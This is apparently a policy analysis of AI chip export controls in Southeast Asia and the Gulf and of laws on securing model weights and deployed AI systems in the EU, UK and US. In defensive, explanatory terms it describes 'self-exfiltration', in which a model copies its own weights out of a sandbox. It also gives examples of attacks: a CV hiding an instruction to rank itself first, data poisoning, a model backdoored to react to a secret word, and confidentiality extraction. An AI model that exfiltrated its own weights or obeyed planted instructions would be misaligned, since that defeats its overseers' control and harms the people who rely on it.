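Under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, Singapore Customs issues permits for the export, transhipment and, in some cases, transit of "strategic goods". The Act has a weapons-related catch-all clause like Malaysia's. Singapore's published control list follows internationally agreed export control regimes, while entry 3A090 is an American category. A company that ships AI chips from Singapore has to check the Singaporean list separately, make truthful customs declarations and obtain any American re-export licence it needs.

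In February 2025, minister Tan See Leng told parliament that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export measures, but expects companies to take account of those that apply to their business. He also said physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, even though the company billed a far larger share there. Customs officers can inspect only the goods that enter the port. If a company in Singapore buys servers and has them sent straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, the main evidence in Singapore is the company's contracts and payments. Prosecutors used that kind of evidence later that month, when they charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would receive the equipment.

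In February 2025, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates Singapore's digital sector, published advisory guidelines on keeping data centre services running and protecting them from attack. The guidelines do not restrict customers by nationality. The government also uses competitive calls to decide who may build large new data centres, and gives heavy weight to energy efficiency. It could use these calls to ask about an operator's customers before construction begins. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported that Singapore was reviewing the November rule.

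### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the main security conditions come from American licences and from agreements between governments. Under a May 2025 agreement, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to those of the United States and to protect American technology from diversion. It also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. Reuters reported that the UAE might import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, but the licences announced later in 2025 were for far fewer.

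| Recipient | Announced approval | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s | Before 2025 |
| Microsoft, UAE | Equivalent of a further 60,400 A100s | September 2025 |
| G42, UAE | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | November 2025 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | Equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | November 2025 |

A GB300 is much more powerful than an A100. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, so 60,400 of them total roughly 300 million. The GB300 is a Blackwell chip, and even at the B200's TPP of 36,000, 35,000 of them total 1.26 billion. G42 and Humain, both state-backed companies, therefore each received permission for more than four times as much computing power as Microsoft's September licences allowed.

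The Commerce Department said the approvals for G42 and Humain depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and that BIS would monitor compliance. It announced the quantities but not the detailed terms, so outsiders cannot tell how often the companies must report or whether American inspectors may enter without notice. BIS can refuse the next batch of chips if a company breaks its conditions, but this threat weakens once the buyer has most of the chips it wants.

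### Moving chips out of a Malaysian data centre

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Johor lawfully bought 800 H200s in 2025. It now wants to send 400 of them, in 50 servers, to its own new data centre in Indonesia. It needs permission from the United States first and then from Malaysia:

1. **Classify the servers.** They fall under 4A090 in the United States and 4U090 in Malaysia, or under the related paragraphs for equipment with encryption. The company gets the manufacturer's classification in writing.
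2. **Check the new site.** It identifies the site's owners, customers and intended uses, and checks whether large Chinese customers will rent the chips.
3. **Apply to BIS for a re-export licence.** The new requirement for Indonesia applies even though the owner stays the same.
4. **Notify Malaysia.** At least 30 days before departure, it sends the assessment form with the American licence, the classification, the technical specifications and evidence about the end user.
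5. **Obtain the Malaysian permit.** If the secretariat requires one, the company applies with the American licence and the classification attached.
6. **Clear customs in both countries.** It makes an export declaration in Malaysia, completes Indonesia's import formalities and keeps proof of arrival.

The company could send Malaysia the form before BIS decides, since the form has a box for shipments without re-export authorisation. That would start the 30 days, but the permit application would still have to wait for the American licence. The Malaysian guideline sets no deadline for the secretariat's reply, so 30 days is a minimum. A company that has already promised the capacity to customers in Indonesia should allow much longer.

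The permissions change with the destination:

| What happens to the H200s | United States | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| The company moves them to another of its sites in Malaysia, for the same use | No transfer, so no new licence | No export notice |
| It sells them to another Malaysian-owned operator in Malaysia | Licence needed | No export notice |
| It sends them to its own site in Indonesia | Licence needed | Notice, and a permit if the secretariat requires one |
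| It sends them to its own site in Japan | Normally no licence | Notice, and a permit if the secretariat requires one |
| It sells them to a company in Shanghai | Licence needed; presumption of denial | Notice, and a permit if the secretariat requires one |

Malaysia's export control does not cover the domestic sale. The shipment to Japan is a smaller problem, because the Malaysian directive requires an American re-export licence that BIS would have no reason to issue. The checklist on the assessment form resolves this by requesting that licence only "if applicable", but the company should explain in writing why it has none. For the sale to Shanghai, the buyer would also need Chinese import approval.

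### Where the governments' demands conflict

The sharpest conflict is over location checks. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, Nvidia will have to show that H200s exported to China remain at their licensed locations. China's Cyberspace Administration feared such functions and questioned the company about them in 2025. Software that only measures a signal's delay cannot shut a chip down, but Chinese officials may not trust Nvidia's assurance of this. Audits would not require new software in the chip, but American auditors would need access to Chinese data centres, which Beijing could refuse.

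American licences also require details of the buyer's customer checks and remote users, which Chinese law may stop the buyer from giving. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in the country to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. BIS enforces export law, so a cautious buyer might seek approval before sharing these details. If approval were refused, the exporter could lose its case-by-case review.

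Beijing's public objections to the American bills are broader. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that a spokesman for China's embassy in Washington condemned "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains. But China's own limits disrupt the same trade. They protect demand for Chinese chips and reduce dependence on a supplier that Washington can cut off. They also make equipment scarce for Chinese AI developers. By late October, one mainland quote for an eight-chip H200 server was about three times its level a year earlier, according to EconoTimes.

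Washington's dispute with Malaysia and Singapore is mainly about evidence. Washington expects both to stop diversion, but Johari said Malaysia needed to know who had re-exported chips and to see the shipping manifests before it could act. Singapore complained that American officials had given it "limited information or assistance" in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. BIS may be withholding evidence to protect intelligence sources or its own cases, but without that evidence a host government can do little more than check paperwork at the port.

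Malaysia's permit gives the United States an extra check on departing chips, at Malaysia's expense. Malaysia hoped the permit would protect its companies from secondary sanctions and preserve its access to chips, on which a large industry depends. Data-centre and cloud investment reached RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The permit did not secure that access. Sixteen months after Malaysia introduced it, BIS imposed its own licence requirement on the country. By then, banks had put about half of the financing deals for new data centres on hold.

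## Protecting model weights and the data centres that hold them

A data centre with every permit for its chips still has to protect the weights of the models it runs, but few laws specify how secure those weights must be. The EU requires "adequate" protection. California requires large developers to publish and follow their security practices, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The United States wrote far more specific rules in 2025 but never enforced them.

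### Where thieves could find the weights

A model with one trillion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 1 terabyte. It fits on a single commercial drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under 15 minutes.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, identified 38 distinct ways to attack a file of model weights. The obvious target is storage, where a developer keeps the master copy, backups and checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved during training. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, noted that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

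Disk encryption does not protect the weights while the model is running, because the chips need them decrypted to do calculations. Each group of servers that runs the model holds a full copy in memory, so a popular model may exist in hundreds of places. A thief with a researcher's password may not need to break into storage or memory. Thieves can also get in through suppliers, because cloud companies, maintenance contractors and software makers all have some access that the developer cannot fully check.

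| Point of exposure | Main safeguards | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encryption, a register of every copy, few people with access | Someone steals the key along with the file |
| Memory during use | Confidential computing | The chip has a flaw, or the attacker can reach the hardware |
| Staff accounts | Multi-factor login, a second person's approval, background checks | A trusted employee helps the thief |
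| Suppliers | Checks for tampering, software reviews, contract terms | The flaw is too well hidden for the buyer to find |
| Outbound connections | Caps on data leaving the site, alarms | The thief takes the file slowly or through several channels |

Confidential computing protects weights while a model runs. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key elsewhere. Before releasing the key, the developer's key server requests a signed report of the machine's hardware and software. If the report matches an approved configuration, the machine receives the key and decrypts the weights inside a protected area. An administrator at the cloud company who copies the memory from outside that area should get only scrambled data. As with location checks, the protection depends on the chip's resistance to physical attack.

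Limits on outbound data can protect model weights even after an intruder gets in. If a site caps outbound traffic on a connection at 1 megabyte per second, a 1-terabyte file takes more than 11 days to copy over it, which gives the security team time to notice. The limits slow down researchers, who often need to move large files for their work. Testers should also try to steal the weights, because a cap on the main connection is useless if an engineer has left a faster one open for backups.

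### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues proposed a scale for comparing developers' defences. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources behind one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million and several months |
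| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million and a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion and several years |

The steps between levels are uneven, with the attacker's budget growing a hundredfold between SL2 and SL3 and again between SL4 and SL5. Each level is defined by the attacks a system can withstand, so a company cannot reach SL3 just by buying the right products. One unprotected backup can leave an otherwise strong system at SL1. When it was published, *Securing AI Model Weights* judged that no developer could reach SL5 without years of work and probably help from national security agencies.

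The scale is now commonly used to describe AI security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, begins to turn the top level into requirements for AI data centres. RAND has applied the same five-level approach to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. RAND does not certify companies, so a developer that claims to be at SL3 is usually reporting its own assessment.

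### The EU's duty to provide adequate security

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate". Most large developers use the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) for guidance. By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed the code, while xAI had signed only this chapter. Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting Article 55.

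Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. As AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains, these must include outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. The company then has to take measures that meet the goal. For unreleased weights, they include:

- a register of every device and place where the company stores the weights;
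- encryption in storage and in transit, and confidential computing where appropriate;
- access only for the people and software that need it, with regular reviews;
- limits on how fast data can leave through interfaces connected to the weights;
- controls on who can enter the data centre.

ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists four further measures against insiders. Companies must check the backgrounds of people who could read or change the weights, train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and inspect training data for signs of tampering. They must also run models in isolated environments (sandboxes) to reduce the risk of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to an outside machine. The code therefore treats the model itself as a possible insider. Companies must also commission independent security reviews to find out whether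 these measures work.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may introduce measures gradually as a model becomes more capable. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since an attacker would gain little by stealing it.

The code's third draft was stricter on one point, setting RAND's SL3 as a minimum. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared that draft with what leading companies already did or had promised to do. The final code instead requires companies to name the attackers they defend against, but does not specify how skilled or well funded those attackers are. Criminals and insiders are roughly the attackers in SL3, so the ambition may be similar, but the Commission has a less precise standard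 to enforce.

The code does not explicitly require defences against foreign intelligence services. The Commission could argue that the developer of a leading model should expect them to attack, so they count as "other expected threat actors". A developer could reply that no company was able to meet SL5 when the Commission published the code. The AI Office could not order corrective measures until August 2026, so companies have had little chance to learn which argument it accepts.

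### General rules for European and British data centres

The EU's NIS2 Directive regulates cloud and data-centre companies, whatever their customers store. It generally covers providers with at least 50 staff, or with annual turnover and assets both above €10 million. These providers must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against security risks, including access control, encryption, staff security, supplier checks and regular testing. Senior managers must approve these measures. A regulation from October 2024 adds detailed technical requirements for cloud and data-centre providers.

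NIS2 makes theft of model weights harder, but it is not designed around them. A cloud provider may secure its buildings and management accounts well while its customer, the AI developer, gives hundreds of employees access to the weights. Under the directive's recitals, the term "data centre service" also does not cover data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes. A developer with its own site could still be covered if the service it sells from there counts as cloud computing, which the directive defines broadly.

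Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill takes a different approach to in-house sites. It would cover most data centres from a rated IT load of 1 megawatt, and "enterprise" data centres, which a company runs for its own use, from 10 megawatts, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and Ofcom would regulate them jointly, according to Mondaq's *Major Changes to UK Cyber Legislation*. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) describes how the Bill would also cover medium and large companies that manage other firms' IT, and let regulators designate critical suppliers. These provisions could cover some of the contractors through whom a thief might reach a data centre.

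These thresholds measure electricity use, which is a poor guide to the value of what a site stores. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory, enough for the 1-terabyte model, and draws about 10 kilowatts. That is a hundredth of the lower threshold, so a small data centre could hold a complete copy of a leading model and fall outside the Bill. Electricity use is a better measure of how many customers an outage would affect, which is the main concern of general infrastructure law.

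Baker McKenzie's *UK Cyber Security Bill* (2026) projected that the Bill, which is still before Parliament, would take full effect by 2028. Until then, a British data centre's duties to protect a developer's weights come mainly from its contract with that developer and from data protection law, which applies only if personal data is involved.

### What California and New York make developers publish

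California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). "Unreleased" most naturally means that the developer has not made the weights public, even if the public can use the model through a chatbot.

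SB 53 sets no minimum standard for these practices. A developer could lawfully state that it defends its weights against criminals but not against foreign governments. The duty to publish still matters because the developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights and then lets one person approve a copy alone, it breaks the law. Vaguer promises are easier to keep, so companies have a reason to word their frameworks cautiously.

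The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may also leave details out of their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Some secrecy is sensible, since a precise account of the defences would help a thief, but the public then has difficulty telling a company with strong confidential measures from one with weak ones. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year.

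New York first chose a stronger duty. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity protections, and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that this would give people recourse against companies that failed to protect them. Reasonableness is a flexible standard, but a court can apply it even when a company's published policy is weak. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, and signed it in December on condition that lawmakers change it.

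The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). From 1 January 2027, large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks (Davis Polk, 2026). New York could still become stricter than California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act. The department already sets specific security requirements for banks, such as multi-factor login, so it has experience writing the kind of detailed rules that the Act lacks.

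Both state laws face federal opposition. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law; that would take a court ruling or an Act of Congress. A developer that waits for either before complying could be in breach on 1 January.

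### The American export control on weights

For a short time, the United States planned to control model weights as it controls chips. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The entry did not cover published weights, or the weights of closed models less powerful than the best model with published weights. A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, though an exception would have covered many transfers to companies headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries.

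The rule also set security conditions for large data centres abroad that wanted BIS's advance approval, known as "validated end user" status, to receive chips without separate licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* was much more specific than the European code. It required data centres to meet a standard consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest security tier for civilian cloud services that the US government buys, and to have an accredited assessor confirm this every year. Other conditions dealt with buildings, staff and deliveries:

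- Server areas could have no windows, and sites needed a constant guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.
- Anyone who could enter unescorted had to pass vetting. Operators were to exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, and look more closely at those who had worked for Chinese companies.
- Operators had to agree a security plan with the chip supplier for each shipment and inspect the goods on arrival.
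- Operators had to store controlled weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used.

The operator had to work out the rate at which each interface needed to send data out for its legitimate purpose, and cap it at that rate. If the weights could still leak within six months at that rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that answers users' questions, and had to secure it against extraction.

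For the 1-terabyte model, the six-month test works out at about 63 kilobytes per second:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

English text averages roughly four bytes per token (the word fragment that a language model produces), so this is about 16,000 tokens per second. A service that gives 1,000 simultaneous users 50 tokens per second each sends about three times as much. Almost any popular model would therefore have needed the narrow interface. The test would have been more useful for maintenance and research connections. These seldom need to send data continuously, and an intruder could use them to copy the file itself.

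BIS delayed the main requirements on data-centre security and staff until 15 January 2026, according to JD Supra (2025). By then, BIS had decided not to enforce the rule, so the date had little practical effect. The conditions were still in the regulations in August 2026, and a reader could easily have mistaken them for current requirements.

The November 2026 repeal of the Diffusion Rule removed entry 4E091. Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that BIS also deleted the clause on weights produced abroad with controlled chips and the approval scheme for data centres. BIS had created an earlier version of that scheme in October 2024, before the Diffusion Rule. Operators that relied on either version should check the amended part 748 before ordering chips.

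Some chip licences still impose security conditions, including those for sales to China under the January 2026 policy and those for the Gulf companies G42 and Humain. In August 2026 the regulations also let American companies in the United Arab Emirates ask BIS for approval to receive chips without a licence. All these conditions apply to chip exports. A developer that sends its weights to a foreign data centre without exporting any chips no longer needs a licence under 4E091, although US sanctions and bans on supporting weapons programmes still apply.

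### One company's weights under all these rules

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in revenue trains a closed model with one trillion weights, using 3 × 10^26 operations. It keeps the master copy in its own data centre in Virginia. It also runs the model on a large cloud provider's servers in Dublin and in rented space at a shared 6-megawatt data centre in London, and it has customers in New York.

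| Rule | Who must act | Does it set a security level? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The developer | Yes: "adequate", which the Commission can judge |
| NIS2 | The cloud provider in Dublin, and perhaps the developer | Yes: "appropriate and proportionate", for the provider's own systems |
| British Bill, once in force | The operator of the London site | Yes: proportionate measures, for the data centre |
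| SB 53 | The developer | No: the developer chooses, publishes and follows its own |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | No, unless New York's regulator adds one |
| Entry 4E091 | Nobody since November 2026 | No: it controlled transfers |
| 2025 conditions for approved data centres | Nobody in practice | They would have required a standard consistent with FedRAMP High |

The training run used 30 times as much compute as the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so Article 55 applies. The article requires adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure and doesn't limit that duty to Europe, which suggests that the copy in Virginia must be protected too. A thief would probably target the least secure site, regardless of its location.

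Suppose 900 employees can read the master copy. Under SB 53, this is lawful if the company commits in its framework only to restricting access "according to business need" and can explain why each employee needs it. It is a violation if the company commits in its framework to limiting access to a small, named team. The Commission has a firmer basis for objecting under the code of practice, which limits access to those who need it and requires regular reviews. NIS2 would not help much, since the Dublin provider does not control who has an account in Virginia.

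A company that chose to defend only against criminals and insiders could publish that choice and comply fully with California's rules. The European Commission could find the protection inadequate for such a capable model and order improvements, but only after deciding that a state attack was foreseeable and that better defences were practical. The 2025 US conditions would have left less room for dispute because they prescribed the controls, but a site could have met all of them and still been unable to stop a top-priority operation by a state.

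## Meeting European and British cybersecurity law when a model is deployed

An attacker who cannot steal a model's weights may still be able to attack the service that runs it. For example, a job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling a screening model to rank that CV first. Two EU laws deal with such attacks. The AI Act covers systems in sensitive uses, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Britain has a voluntary code, which became the basis for a European standard.

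### Which laws apply

The AI Act's strictest security duties apply to high-risk systems, a category based on a system's purpose. According to the National Law Review, the category covers safety components in certain regulated products and listed sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Whether the CRA applies depends on how customers receive the product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of European Commission guidance, says users must be able to download, install or otherwise obtain the software and run it on their side. Software that runs only on the provider's servers is usually outside the CRA, though the NIS2 Directive covers medium-sized and larger cloud companies.

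Many installed apps also need a server. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), the CRA's official text, that server's software counts as part of the product if the manufacturer developed or commissioned it and the product cannot perform one of its functions without it.

| Product | High-risk under the AI Act? | Covered by the CRA? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool used in a browser | Yes | Usually not |
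| Hiring tool with an installed app | Yes | Yes, including the company's own server software that the app needs |
| Writing assistant installed on a laptop | No | Yes |
| General chatbot used in a browser | No | Usually not |
| AI server sold to a data centre | No | Yes |

### What Article 15 requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Providers must state their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use, but the article does not set a minimum accuracy score. Buyers may struggle to compare two systems if the providers used different measures, so the Commission must encourage common benchmarks.

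Robustness means that a system keeps working despite errors, faults and unexpected conditions. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes failures caused by an attacker from those that arise naturally, such as when the data a model processes in use differ from its training data. A hiring tool trained on German CVs may assess Polish ones badly without being attacked. Providers must also control feedback loops in systems that keep learning. If a hiring tool learned from its own shortlists, it could reinforce its early mistakes.

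Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change how a system behaves. Article 15 lists four kinds of attack. The definitions below of data poisoning and confidentiality attacks also draw on ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example in a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Adds malicious data to the training set | Inserts fake hiring records that favour one university |
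| Model poisoning | Tampers with a ready-made component that the developer trains further | Publishes a free language model that reacts to a secret word |
| Adversarial input | Designs an input that makes the model err | Hides an instruction in a CV |
| Confidentiality attack | Extracts secret information, for example by analysing the model's answers | Asks repeated questions to uncover a past applicant's salary |

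The article does not mention prompt injection, the usual name for hiding instructions in text that a model reads. The hidden instruction in the CV probably still counts, because it is an input designed to cause a mistake and the applicant has no authority to change the ranking.

Providers need only take measures appropriate to the risks. No known filter catches every hidden instruction, so a provider would probably have to show that it uses several layers of defence. It could strip invisible text from CVs, limit what the model can do and have a recruiter check the ranking.

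### Showing compliance, and by when

A provider must assess its system against these requirements before putting it on the market. For uses on the sensitive list, such as hiring, the provider does this itself, except that biometric systems may need an outside assessor, called a notified body. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the assessment is part of the product's existing safety procedure.

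Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists evidence that could show compliance, such as records of a system's accuracy, error rates and limits, and reports of tests under difficult conditions. Harmonised standards would make compliance easier to show, because a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. These are European technical standards that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal.

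The standards for high-risk AI are late, which was one reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. Until the standards arrive, providers have to use their own evidence to argue that their protection is "appropriate", and authorities in different countries may reach different answers.

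| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the sensitive list, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes realistic sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

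Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit by then, it can keep selling the same model unchanged. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 15 for years. If the tool is intended for public authorities, however, the provider must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early and put off redesigns, perhaps including ones that would improve security.

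From 2 December 2026, the new ban on sexual images imposes a security duty on providers of some systems that are not high-risk. It applies to an image generator even if its provider never intended it to make such images. The provider breaks the law if the generator lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the images without significant technical changes. The European Union's examples of safeguards include refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and abuse detection. Providers must also account for foreseeable attempts to get round these safeguards and correct misuse that users report.

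### Products under the Cyber Resilience Act

Most duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) start on 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 of the AI Act begins to apply to hiring tools. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents under the CRA since 11 September 2026.

Before selling a product, the manufacturer must assess its cybersecurity risks and remove known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit. According to Orrick, the Commission's guidance does not let manufacturers use their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs to decide how much risk is acceptable. If they cannot reduce a risk enough, they may have to change the product's design or purpose. For a high-risk AI system, the assessment must cover data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

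The manufacturer must keep testing the product after the sale and update its tests as new threats appear. It must provide security updates without delay and, where technically feasible, separately from new features. Consumer products should normally install updates automatically, unless the user opts out. Security updates are harder to make for AI models. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code without affecting the rest of a program, but retraining a model to resist one kind of hidden instruction may change its other answers too.

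The support period must last at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. An app sold in January 2028 would normally need security updates until January 2033, by which time its developer may have replaced the underlying model many times. A manufacturer may limit updates to the latest version of its software if customers can switch to it for free and without paying to adapt their equipment. If the new version has a larger model that needs a better chip, the manufacturer must keep the old version secure as well.

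The law treats a product as new after a "substantial modification", which is a change to its purpose or an update that significantly alters its cybersecurity risks. Replacing the model inside an app could qualify. The manufacturer would then have to reassess the affected parts and reconsider the support period. If another company makes the change, it takes on the manufacturer's duties.

The manufacturer's duties do not apply to free, open-source software unless someone makes money from it, for example by charging for it or by requiring users' personal data for purposes other than security or compatibility. Organisations that support open-source projects intended for commercial use face lighter rules. Model weights that are free to download may not count as open source, because the legal definition requires openly shared source code and the freedom to use, change and redistribute it, and some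 developers publish weights under licences that restrict certain uses.

How a manufacturer proves compliance depends on the product's main function:

| Class of product | Example | Who assesses its cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Installed writing assistant | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Smart door lock | The manufacturer, if it applies a suitable harmonised standard; otherwise an outside body |
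| Important, class II | AI system that detects network intrusions | An outside body |
| Critical | Smartcard | An outside body; the Commission may require a European certificate |

A product does not become a class II product just because it contains a firewall. But class I manufacturers cannot yet count on assessing their own products. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026) notes that the Official Journal had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the CRA. The maker of a class I product such as a smart lock will need an outside assessor if no such standard covers it by December 2027.

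High-risk AI systems normally follow the AI Act's assessment procedure even when the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) also applies. But if the CRA classes a product as important or critical and the AI Act would let the provider do its own assessment, the product's cybersecurity must go through the stricter CRA procedure. The provider still assesses everything else under the AI Act.

A high-risk system that meets the CRA's essential requirements also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers them. The Digital Omnibus repeated this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The provider must still show that the system meets Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

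### The British code and EN 304 223

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles for protecting AI systems, from their design to their disposal. The code is voluntary. Anyone who claims to follow it must meet the provisions containing "shall", but failing to do so is not illegal. The UK government's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports that 80 per cent of the 123 responses to its consultation supported the plan for a code and an international standard.

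The code is mainly for three groups: developers, who create or adapt AI models and systems; system operators, who build them into an organisation's infrastructure; and data custodians, who control the data the systems use. One company may belong to all three. The code does not cover academics who build systems only for research. It probably also excludes companies that sell models without developing or deploying them, although the government's general software code is likely to apply to them.

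The government submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards organisation, which published a first version in April 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* described that version as 13 principles divided into 72 that organisations can track. ETSI adopted it as a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that the standard also builds on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies.

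EN 304 223 is more specific than Article 15. Among other things, organisations that follow it must:

- test any released model again before using it;
- publish a digital fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of each model component they share, so that recipients can detect tampering;
- record where public training data came from, because poisoning may come to light only after training;
- protect a model that outsiders can query, for example by limiting how often they can do so;
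- give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems.

Following EN 304 223 does not create a legal presumption of compliance with Article 15. The Estonian standards body's catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no related EU directive or regulation. A provider can still use the standard to organise its evidence. But the standard lets system operators weigh the cost of security measures and their company's risk tolerance, which are not an accepted basis for judging risk under the Commission's CRA guidance. A company could therefore follow the standard in full and still not comply with the CRA.

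### A hiring tool built on a rented model

Suppose that in January 2028 an Irish company with 80 employees launches a tool that ranks job applicants. The company rents a general-purpose model from an American developer, adds its own instructions and a set of past hiring decisions, and sells the tool to a German retailer. The retailer's recruiters can use the tool in a browser or install an app.

| Company | Role | Main security duties |
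|---|---|---|
| American developer | Supplies the model | Agree in writing what information, technical access and help it will give; secure the model under Article 55 if it has systemic risk |
| Irish company | Provider of the high-risk system and manufacturer of the app | Meet Article 15; meet the CRA for the app; secure its cloud service under NIS2 |
| German retailer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the tool and monitor how it works |

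If an applicant's hidden instruction works, the Irish company is mainly responsible for fixing the problem. It can filter CVs and change its own instructions to the model, but it cannot retrain the American developer's model. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the help the Irish company needs to comply, and after the Digital Omnibus either could be fined for failing to do so. But a small customer may have little bargaining power with a large developer that offers everyone the same contract.

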